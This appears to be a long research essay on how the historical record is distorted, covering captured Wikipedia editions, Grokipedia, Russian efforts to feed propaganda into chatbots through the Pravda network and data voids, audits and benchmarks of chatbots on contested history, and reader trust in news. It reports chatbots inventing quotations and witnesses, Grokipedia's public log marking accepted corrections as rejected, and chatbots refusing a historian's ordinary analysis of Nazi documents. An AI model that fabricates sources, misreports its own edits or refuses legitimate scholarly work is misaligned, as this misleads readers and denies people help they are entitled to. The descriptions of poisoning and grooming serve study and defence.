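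The group could not prevent this because it had captured only one edition. Stewards, whom volunteers elect to serve across all editions, held powers the group could not take away. The page histories were also intact, so critics could show who had changed an article and how. But correction took most of a decade, during which a Croatian student who looked up Jasenovac would have found the false description first. Nobody appears to have measured how many readers believed it.

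### The comparison with Serbia

Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Montenegrin are so similar that many linguists treat them as one language. Wikipedia has separate editions for the first three and an older Serbo-Croatian edition for speakers of all four. Kharazian and colleagues asked why one group took complete control of the Croatian edition but not the others. They call this governance capture, meaning that a small aligned group takes over an institution's decision-making.

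| Edition | Launched | Articles | Active editors per month | Devices used to read it per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbo-Croatian | January 2002 | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | December 2002 | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbian | February 2003 | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | February 2003 | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |

Between April and October 2022, the researchers interviewed 15 people: five from the Croatian edition, four from the Serbian, five who worked across editions and one from English Wikipedia. They coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into themes, from which they concluded that three features together had made the capture possible.

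The Croatian edition was valuable to nationalists because it had a large audience and its readers and editors cared about national history. The Serbian edition was about as valuable to them. The Bosnian edition had fewer readers, and editors described the Serbo-Croatian edition as a place for "outcasts" tired of nationalist quarrels.

Croatian Wikipedia also closed its administrative posts early. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled making people administrators after one month of editing and bureaucrats after two. The Croatian edition's founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and one of their successors was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat. New people could gain these posts only by befriending the group. Many editors left, so fewer remained to resist. The Serbian administrators were politically mixed, and one editor thought this had kept disputes from escalating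 because neither camp ever had the upper hand.

Finally, personal relationships counted for more than rules on Croatian Wikipedia. One Croatian editor compared the administrators to medieval lords whose only fear was that another administrator might object. As late as June 2021, the edition's page on administrators had no procedure for removing one, and there was no written blocking policy. Serbian Wikipedia had both. It also required voters in administrator elections to have an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits, which would have made it harder to supply the five false supporters. A local association, Wikimedia Serbia, brought in newcomers and attracted outside attention.

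This account is plausible, but two cases cannot show how much each feature mattered. The Serbian edition had both open administrator posts and formal rules, while the Croatian edition had neither. Kharazian and colleagues predict a medium risk for an edition with only one of these protections, but had no such edition to study. Openness alone might be dangerous, since an organised group could have gained administrator posts in the Serbian edition after a month's work.

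The two editions also differed in size, which limits the comparison. They had similar readerships, but the Serbian edition had three times as many articles and nearly twice as many active editors. More people speak Serbian, which explains part of the gap, and the capture drove Croatian editors away. Even so, a larger community is harder to take over, whatever its rules.

The interviews also have weaknesses. They took place after the outcome was known, and a founder of Serbian Wikipedia had reason to remember its early choices as wise. None of the three researchers spoke Croatian or Serbian fluently, so they worked in English. They wrote to two former administrators who had reportedly led the capture, but neither replied.

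Serbian Wikipedia avoided capture, but that did not make it accurate. An earlier study found that its article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosniaks, at first played down the killings. Editors then fought over the text. Such fights are a poor way to write history, but they leave an article open to correction, which Croatian Wikipedia's Jasenovac article was not.

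### The Foundation's explanation

In its 2021 assessment, the Wikimedia Foundation put much of the blame for the Croatian edition's capture on the decision to split one language into national editions. In a shared encyclopedia, a Croatian nationalist would have had to argue with Serbs and Bosniaks. Once each nation had its own edition, many of the people most likely to object were editing the other editions.

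Kharazian and colleagues call the split into national editions an explanation that is "incomplete at best", because it also produced the Serbian and Bosnian editions, and neither was completely taken over. They are right that the split cannot explain why only the Croatian edition was. But their own account depends on the split, since it was the national editions that nationalists found worth controlling. The split probably created the danger of a takeover, and weak rules in the Croatian edition allowed one to happen.

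The Bosnian case is also less clear than they suggest. Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* describes how historians and political scientists began adding well-sourced entries to Bosnian Wikipedia in March 2021. Administrators deleted much of this work, sometimes within seconds. If these academics were right about the administrators' motive, the edition's small audience did not protect it.

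The Foundation's assessor also criticised how Wikimedia governs itself above the level of individual editions. The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, quotes the assessor's view that the failure of formal complaints to resolve the Croatian problem exposed a "significant weakness" in this system. Other editions have had similar trouble. In a complaint that volunteers closed in 2019, editors described private coordination, false accounts and revisionist articles on the Armenian genocide at Azerbaijani Wikipedia. One administrator lost his post, but a steward acknowledged that the underlying problems remained.

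### Holocaust history on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has the open administrative posts and extensive rules that Kharazian and colleagues recommend, and far more editors than the Croatian or Serbian editions. More than 200 editors joined its public debate over archive.today. A dispute about Poland shows that a few people may still dominate a specialised subject there.

In February 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein published *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*. They examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion pages, and interviewed editors. They argued that a small group of editors had spent a decade promoting a Polish nationalist account that minimised Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how many Poles had rescued Jews, and blamed Jews for their own persecution. Editors they had accused rejected the charge.

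For about 15 years, English Wikipedia falsely stated that Germans had gassed some 200,000 Poles at a camp in Warsaw. The camp existed, but historians have found no evidence of mass gassing there. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz exposed the error in 2019.

English Wikipedia's arbitration committee, a panel of elected volunteers, took up the dispute in March 2023 without waiting for an editor to bring a case. In May it banned several editors from the subject and strengthened an existing requirement for scholarly sources. It ruled only on editors' conduct, because it does not decide what articles should say.

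This restraint is sensible because a panel with authority over historical truth would be an obvious target for the next group that wanted to capture Wikipedia. But a panel that judges conduct may not notice an editor who politely misrepresents sources for years. Grabowski and Klein wanted the Foundation to bring in scholars when the volunteers' own procedures failed. The committee's rule on sources partly meets this aim by giving scholarship priority without making any scholar the judge, but someone still has to check that each book supports the sentence that cites it.

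An editor who fought climate denial across several language editions told Kharazian and colleagues that Wikipedia's defences against disinformation are good but need many editors, and that less visible articles on English Wikipedia may not have enough. Even a well-known subject like wartime Poland can have too few, because not many editors can read the Polish sources.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's LLM, Grok, writes the articles. Fortune (2025) reported Musk as saying that Grok would examine a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrite it accordingly. The site began with about 885,000 articles and had over six million by August 2026.

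Readers can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. By early 2026 Grok was also making more than three quarters of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted two thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. On 31 January it proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein never mentioned Musk, although a batch released the day before had mentioned him several times.

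Grokipedia stopped processing suggested corrections around 24 April 2026. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found 13,002 suggestions waiting for a decision three months later. They also compared about 480 pages with older Wayback Machine snapshots and found no change in the text since late April. The public log was unreliable too. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the site began to list many accepted corrections as rejected, including nine of the ten launch-week edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, although the article seemed to contain them. Adair (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Grokipedia resumed updating in late September.

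#### Its sources

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly every article on Grokipedia at its launch with the Wikipedia version. More than half carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were very similar to the originals. Grok had rewritten the others more freely, including most articles on history, politics and controversial subjects.

Wikipedia's editors keep a list that rates frequently discussed sources. Sources they rate "generally unreliable" made up 2.9 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 5.4 percent of Grokipedia's. On controversial subjects, 21.7 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia had blacklisted. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which Wikipedia never cited, 42 times.

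Musk's supporters could object that this judges Grokipedia by Wikipedia's standards. Triedman also did contract work for a branch of Wikimedia, though not on this study. But the researchers got similar results with reliability scores that other academics had compiled from several rating services.

They also found more than 1,000 links to conversations with Grok, which were not independent sources because Grok had also written the encyclopedia. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cited a conversation in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer included a warning that some of the material was speculative.

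Triedman and Mantzarlis counted more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains than among Wikipedia's. But a later study, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025), found that Grokipedia relied proportionally less on scholarship and journalism, and more on think tanks, campaign groups and user-generated content. It classified nearly 600,000 individual citations in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles, collected in September 2026. Grok's sourcing may have changed between the two studies, but they also sampled different articles and counted different things. Mehdizadeh and colleagues caution that a source's type does not show whether it is accurate.

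#### The case against Wikipedia

Musk considers Wikipedia biased to the left. Its co-founder Jimmy Wales calls Musk's claims "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. The other co-founder, Larry Sanger, sides with the critics. According to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, he wants Wikipedia to drop its source blacklists, which he thinks exclude conservative outlets, and to allow competing articles on the same subject.

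Some evidence supports this complaint. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews research that found Wikipedia fairly neutral overall but less so on American politics, where the direction of the bias has shifted over time. One study it cites found that both Wikipedia and Grokipedia mostly framed controversial subjects in left-leaning terms, though Grokipedia did so slightly less.

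Grokipedia does not seem to have removed the bias. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a language classifier to estimate the political sympathies of whoever wrote each sentence in the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Nine in ten biographies of Republicans read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with only about half of those of Democrats. Among politicians who had served in Congress, those with more conservative voting records had more conservative-sounding biographies on both sites, but the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Grok may be writing about each politician in the way that politician's supporters would. Koch and Posztos found no extra favour for Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent money. They acknowledge that the classifier cannot reliably tell whether a writer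 is taking sides or describing a politician's position.

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles about him. Wikipedia's had 700 words and no errors, but it focused on trivial events and contained no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's had 5,600 words and at least 32 errors, and another Grokipedia article confused him with a baseball player of the same name. He still thinks AI could help Wikipedia's editors find missing material and balance their articles. Sanger's review, *Grokipedia*, traces several errors to bad sources that Grok used uncritically.

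Grokipedia has no community elections to rig, so nobody can capture it the way the Croatian group captured Croatian Wikipedia. Its owner already has the control that the group had to seize. Readers who think an article is wrong can appeal only to Grok, and for five months in 2026 they couldn't do even that. Wikipedia's biases are easier to challenge because other editors can see the dispute and change the text.

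### AI text, readers and editors

By 2009, bots were making about 16 percent of the edits to the English Wikipedia, mostly routine repairs such as removing vandalism. Its editors have been much stricter about AI that writes articles. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete a page without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had checked an LLM's output, such as references to works that do not exist. In March 2026 they prohibited using LLMs to write or rewrite articles, except for light copyediting and translations that an editor checks. Other language editions set their own rules.

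The ban is hard to enforce against someone who edits AI output well, and it does not stop a group from using AI to take over an edition. Serbian Wikipedia's voting requirements depend on false accounts taking work to maintain. An LLM could make plausible small edits from fifty accounts for three months, and all fifty might then qualify to vote. Checkusers would have to find the connection between the accounts, so it would matter even more who appointed the checkusers.

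Wikipedia also needs enough people to check its articles. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia fell from about 51,000 in 2007 to about 31,000 in 2013, though it has since partly recovered. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by roughly 8 percent in a year, and blamed AI summaries and social media. Most editors begin as readers, so people who get Wikipedia's facts from a chatbot are less likely to notice a mistake on the site and fix it.

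Grokipedia does not seem to have drawn people away from Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf, cited by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that pages with a Grokipedia counterpart received more views and human edits after Grokipedia's launch. Editing increased most where the two versions differed most. Some people may have read Grokipedia's version and gone to Wikipedia to compare, although the study could not follow individual readers between the sites.

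## Chatbots as readers of the record: the Pravda network and tests on contested history

When someone asks a chatbot about Jasenovac instead of opening Wikipedia, whether they get the historical record depends partly on which sources the chatbot uses and how it handles false ones.

### Two routes into an answer

An LLM picks up facts and attitudes from its training data, much of which comes from the web. A page in that data can affect answers for as long as people use the model, but the answers won't show which pages contributed.

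Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question and write their answer from the pages they find, so a false page can reach readers soon after publication. The chatbot may even list it as a source. *AI Manipulation*, on the researcher Carl Miller's website, notes that this kind of interference works "without touching the model at all". A propagandist probably needs a great many pages to influence training, but might need only one to influence an answer based on a search if nobody else has written about the subject.

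Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that AI systems will absorb or retrieve it and repeat it. They use "data void" for a subject with so little reliable material online that unreliable material dominates what people and chatbots find.

### The Pravda network

In the debate about grooming, suspicion falls mainly on a group of pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network. According to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), the sites produce nothing original and copy posts in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

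In early 2025, researchers estimated that the Pravda network had about 150 sites and had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. CheckFirst's dataset of November 2026 holds more than 15 million articles from 88 sites in 47 languages. The two site counts may be based on different criteria, but the number of articles has clearly grown fast.

Internal documents from a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, are better evidence that Russian propagandists aim to influence chatbots than a flood of articles, which doesn't prove intent. The agency is under American, British and EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained 73 of the documents. They describe plans for reference sites that look like Wikipedia, including one for Armenia with misleading material about the country's prime minister.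 At least three such sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. For Germany, the agency planned about 200,000 pages to influence search engines and chatbots.

These documents show what the agency intended, not whether it worked. Contractors also have a reason to promise their clients a great deal.

### A third of answers or a twentieth

In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33 percent of answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a rate of only 5 percent (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

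Researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Twenty-one answers confirmed a false claim and 34, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim. Whether a chatbot cited a Pravda site depended heavily on the kind of question.

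| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims (3 questions) | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report (5) | Whether Zelensky banned Truth Social | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims from Pravda stories (5) | Whether the Pentagon oversees 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (13%) |

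Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations. It cited a Pravda site in 35 percent of its 80 answers to the questions in the lower two rows. The published rate of 8 percent would have been 35 percent if the study had tested only Copilot on those questions, and zero if it had asked only about famous claims.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, but the scoring differed too. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard did not separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts. Neither study can show how often ordinary users see these claims, because only the AI companies know what people ask.

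Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, not grooming, explain the citations. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. This argument is persuasive about the citations but explains less about the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited a Pravda site. Its false claims may have come from other websites or from training, or Gemini may have made them up.

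Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations, since grooming is something a publisher does and a data void is a condition that helps it succeed. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), NewsGuard's own McKenzie Sadeghi describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. A network that copies everything into 47 languages will fill some gaps whether or not anyone planned it, and a chatbot's answers cannot reveal the publisher's motives.

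### Audits from 2026

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. It used one neutral question about each story and one that assumed the story was true. For example, it asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected that premise, and on average they debunked the 15 stories about three quarters of the time.

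The chatbots also did better than search engines, whose first page of results more often left a false story unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Some of the chatbots' failures were partial. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

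GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on known data voids. Both repeated the Russian claim in about 70 percent of answers, though often with a source or a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in about 34 percent of all its answers, and Claude in about 20 percent. When the testers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to an unqualified yes.

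Demos, a British think tank, tested five models with claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenaries. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6 percent of answers treated the group's material as credible or as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots sometimes go along with the premise of leading questions. It fairly disputes that this proves Russia rigged the websites for AI, although the bad answers can mislead users either way.

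The highest figure for how often chatbots cite state-aligned sources comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of the answers the think tank studied. But an answer can cite state media to contradict it.

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
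|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | False claim repeated | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Famous and obscure claims | False claim confirmed | 5% |
| Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2026 | Global conflicts | State-aligned source present | 57% |
| Demos, 2026 | Lurid claims from one fake group | Claim treated as credible or debatable | 16.6% |
| NPR, 2026 | Recent false stories | No clear debunking | about 25% |
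| GDI, 2026 | Known data voids only | Claim repeated, with or without a warning | 70–71% |

The audits used different questions and counted different things, so their figures provide little evidence about whether chatbots are improving. They do suggest that chatbots handle a false story fairly well once a reliable source has written about it, and much less well when none has.

Blocking bad sites may not be enough to fix this, because it does not supply accurate information. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 matched answers, down from 30. Yet the answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before, though with only 34 pairs the test could have missed a modest improvement.

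Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are less accurate when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. He and others also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once the fact-checks are in its training data. An archive or newspaper could therefore help by publishing a plain answer to an obscure question, even if few people visit the page. Publishers who block crawlers to protect their income may be leaving some of these questions to propagandists, who want their material copied.

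### What models absorb in training

When a chatbot can search the web, auditors cannot easily tell whether its answer came from the search or from its training. The Institute of the Estonian Language avoided this problem by testing 60 models without web access, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). The models answered 75 questions in English, Estonian and Russian about 14 propaganda narratives. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models scored highest and that Mistral's were in the bottom third. An earlier Claude model scored the answers and might have favoured other Claude models, though disinformation experts had checked its judgments.

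A government can also influence training without setting out to. In a *Nature* study that NPR describes, researchers asked LLMs about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English, and got more positive answers in Chinese. They found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. The difference between languages could have other causes, but *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) summarises research that tested the effect of training data directly. It found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and then trained models further on it, which made them more favourable to the government.

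A state that controls its press supplies much of the text in its language, and AI developers collect that text to train models. A model trained only on what Polish censors allowed into print in 1975 would have learned almost nothing about who was responsible for the Katyn massacre.

Some developers now filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers excluded blacklisted domains and removed Russian-language text on certain topics, because much of it comes from a country that legally restricts what people can publish. This may keep out propaganda, but a broad filter could also discard honest Russian-language accounts of those topics.

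### The HistoricalMisinfo benchmark

Most of these audits concern recent news. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 contested historical events from 45 countries, collected in a dataset called HistoricalMisinfo. For each event, the researchers wrote a factual account and a revisionist one based on distortions that governments or political movements had promoted. For the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym in the Urals, the factual account describes contaminated villages, while the revisionist one describes a minor industrial accident and dismisses reports of radiation as foreign lies.

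The researchers turned every event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a fact check, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Five models responded to all 5,500 requests. Three LLMs then judged by majority vote whether each response was closer to the factual account.

Under neutral requests, the share of non-factual responses ranged from 10.6 percent for Grok-3-mini to 31.6 percent for Mistral-7B. Outright endorsement of the revisionist account was rare: even for Mistral-7B, it made up only 4.2 percent of the non-factual responses, or roughly one in 75 of all the model's responses.

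More often the models softened what had happened or treated both accounts as equally valid. A softened answer might call a famine caused by the state "agricultural difficulties". A reader who doesn't already know the history may not question such wording, as with the "collection and labor camp" on Croatian Wikipedia.

The rate of non-factual responses varied widely with the kind of request. Requests for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most, while requests for fact checks, structured records and textbook passages produced the fewest. One model, asked for a museum label about the 1957 disaster, invented a dam breach that killed hundreds of people. Curators who use an LLM to draft labels should probably have it establish the facts in a separate step and then check them. Some of the variation may come from the scoring, however. A request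 for debate arguments can call for both sides, and the judges could count a response as non-factual if it presented both sides without choosing between them.

The researchers also rewrote the requests to ask for the revisionist version, for instance as a post defending a country against "false accusations". The non-factual share then rose to between 80.7 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 96.9 percent for Mistral-7B. These figures show how easily a revisionist could obtain speeches, articles and labels for other people to read. They are weak evidence of whether chatbots mislead curious users, because people who make such requests already know what they want. Newer models may refuse more often, as GPT-5.2 did when Costello and Pelrine's team asked it to promote conspiracy theories.

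The exact percentages deserve some caution. All five models were medium-sized, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The judges also disagreed, classing between 8 and 28 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral responses as non-factual, depending on the judge. In a check on 30 responses, the judges' majority verdict agreed with five human raters' majority verdict 86 percent of the time. No professional historian helped choose the events or write the accounts. The ranking of models is more reliable than the percentages, since all three judges put Grok-3-mini first and Mistral-7B last under neutral requests.

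### Wartime atrocities in Ukraine

For *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) wrote 74 questions about atrocities against Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in Ukraine during the Second World War, and put them to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two people compared the 666 answers with accounts based on historians' work.

At best, a chatbot answered about half of the questions in a given language accurately. Accuracy was higher on general questions about the Holocaust, at about 70 percent for Bard and ChatGPT in English. The chatbots usually answered correctly about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where Germans shot about 33,000 Jews in September 1941, but less often about lesser-known killings such as the pogrom in Lviv. None of ChatGPT's answers in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians was fully correct. Bard added false details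 in response to more than half of the questions, and some answers included quotations from invented witnesses.

The researchers collected these answers in September 2023, before any of today's leading models existed, so the accuracy rates are out of date, but the pattern may persist. Answers about obscure events were worse than answers about famous ones, as in the tests on data voids, and quality depended on the language of the question. This is a particular problem when people whose families lived through an event ask about it in their own language and get a worse answer than someone asking in English.

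### What historians have found

The strongest evidence that AI can help people learn more from records comes from the Canadian historian Mark Humphries. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes asking OpenAI's new model who drew an anonymous sketchbook in Yale's Beinecke Library from an 1808 journey between Montreal and Fort William. He had spent many hours on the question without success.

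The model named an obscure French nobleman, the Vicomte de Chabot, in 22 minutes. It had found a footnote mentioning Chabot's journals, held in two archives, in a 2014 doctoral thesis about refugees from the French Revolution, and it predicted that the journals would confirm the identification. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s latest model cracked a historical mystery*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, says Humphries then checked the journals and found an entry in which Chabot described making one of the sketches. Historians of the Canadian fur trade would have had little reason to read that thesis, so the journals, though intact, had reached almost none of the people who needed them.

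Chabot's sketchbook resembled a data void because very few sources covered it, but nobody had filled the gap with false pages. The model also had time to search, and someone who knew the field checked its conclusion against a primary source. A reader who asks a quick question about an obscure event usually has none of these advantages.

In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Jordan Sand (2026), who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, reports a much worse result with a source that was not online. Sand asked three chatbots what a Japanese schoolgirl had written about Saipan, where American and Japanese forces fought in 1944, in a diary her family printed privately in 2019. She had spent the war in the Japanese countryside, but Gemini Pro said she was a typist on Saipan and credited her with an opening line from a soldier's diary that is widely quoted online. ChatGPT invented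 quotations. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, correctly replied that it knew of no public record.

Sand asked only one initial question, so the results can't be used to rank the models. But they do show how a well-known account can displace an obscure one. Chabot's journals were at least cited in a footnote that the model could follow. So an archive that cannot afford to digitise its papers might still help researchers find them by putting detailed catalogue entries online.

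AI has led Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, to Japanese foreign ministry records she didn't know existed. But in *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) also describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. It named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author, but Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. It then pointed her to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, and she confirmed that the mention was there. In a later session, it told her that Goebbels had never mentioned the book.

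In a third session, ChatGPT linked to what it called a scholarly resource. It was a neo-Nazi edition on the Internet Archive, with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr. Waddington recognised all these errors because she already knew the subject, and she argues that only the people who least need the tool can see its failures.

She also describes chatbots that refused to work with ordinary teaching documents. One would not analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of Hitler's war plans that prosecutors used at Nuremberg, even though she had supplied a link. Another began reading the minutes of a 1939 conference between Hitler and his commanders, then stopped and claimed it could not process the file. Developers may intend such refusals to prevent the spread of Nazi propaganda, but here they stopped a historian from using the chatbots to analyse evidence against the Nazis.

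Waddington's students at Leeds now spend nine weeks comparing chatbots' answers with published scholarship. This teaches them to notice omissions as well as false statements, which is useful because a softened account may contain nothing false to look up. Most people who ask a chatbot about the past lack the training and the time to do this, and they may not even open the sources it lists.

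## Journalism when fakes are cheap and assistants summarise the news

Readers who cannot check a picture or a chatbot's answer themselves can rely on a newspaper to do it. But fakes might make them distrust everything, including the newspaper. In early 2025 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily with about 285,000 online subscribers, worked with three university economists to test this on its own readers.

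### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, found that a newspaper's readers who learned how hard AI images are to detect trusted news less but used the newspaper more. The newspaper invited subscribers by email, and a few website visitors by pop-up, to take a short picture quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, all but 1,004 were subscribers.

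A random half of the participants saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones came from AI. They got 28 percent of the answers right, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The other half had to name the countries where similar photographs were taken, and got 88 percent right.

People who took the AI quiz became 0.31 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation. They also trusted every outlet in the survey a little less, from public television to TikTok. The average fall in trust was 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper, but 0.05 in an updated presentation that Campante and colleagues gave in July 2026. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by only about 0.02 points, from 2.91 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

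The researchers could track the later reading of about 6,000 of these people. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 percent more often than the others. That is one extra visit per person every nine days, and the difference faded within weeks.

The effect on cancellations lasted longer. After five months, about 2.9 percent of the AI-quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, against 4.1 percent of the others. The rate was nearly a third lower, but the difference was between roughly 90 cancellations and 125. The true difference could plausibly be as small as 0.3 percentage points or as large as 2.1. The researchers estimate that keeping these extra subscribers would earn the newspaper €456,000 a year, which gives it a commercial reason to help readers spot fakes.

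### How trust can fall while use rises

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Every outlet makes errors, and readers prefer the outlets that make fewer. AI fakes add errors at every outlet, but a trustworthy outlet can keep some of the fakes out. Readers may then trust that outlet less than before but use it more, because the alternatives have got worse faster.

Suppose a reader weights each source in inverse proportion to its error, which is 1 for a newspaper and 4 for a social media feed. The newspaper then gets 80 percent of the weight. If fakes add 4 to each error, the newspaper's share falls to 62 percent. But if its picture editors stop nine tenths of its new errors, its error rises only to 1.4 and its share grows to 85 percent. With these invented numbers, the newspaper gains weight only if it stops more than three quarters of its new errors.

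In the formula for settled belief, only the ratio of the institution's weight to the persuader's matters, so a newspaper that loses some trust could still gain influence if the persuader loses proportionally more. However, the experiment measured visits and subscriptions, not what people believed about the news.

The pattern of reading fits the explanation fairly well. The clearest increase was in political and economic news, among people who usually read little about politics. Sports reading did not increase, which suggests that the quiz did more than remind people that the website existed.

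### People who do not subscribe

The results provide much less evidence about people with no attachment to a newspaper. Heavy readers visited more often after the AI quiz, but light readers did not change their habits. The quiz also did not raise the amount people said they would pay for news. The same researchers registered a second trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), which used an article on how to spot fake videos. It covered about 150,000 people, but they were all subscribers too.

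Most people in the experiment already gave the newspaper nearly the highest possible score for trust, so the result may not hold for people who trust newspapers less. In the model, someone who thinks a newspaper is as unreliable as a social media feed has no reason to switch to it when both get worse.

Experiments on the wider public suggest that such people may simply become more doubtful. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports tests of several strategies against misinformation on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Afterwards, people believed fewer false claims but were also more sceptical of true ones. A newspaper that warns the public about fakes may therefore keep its subscribers while making everyone else less likely to believe accurate reporting.

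### What fact-checks do to belief

A fact-check gives evidence about one claim, so it might be less likely than a general warning to spread doubt. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom at the same time. They used 22 statements, according to IDDP's *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?* Two of these, that salt water kills the virus that causes Covid-19 and that the planet is cooling, were used in all four countries.

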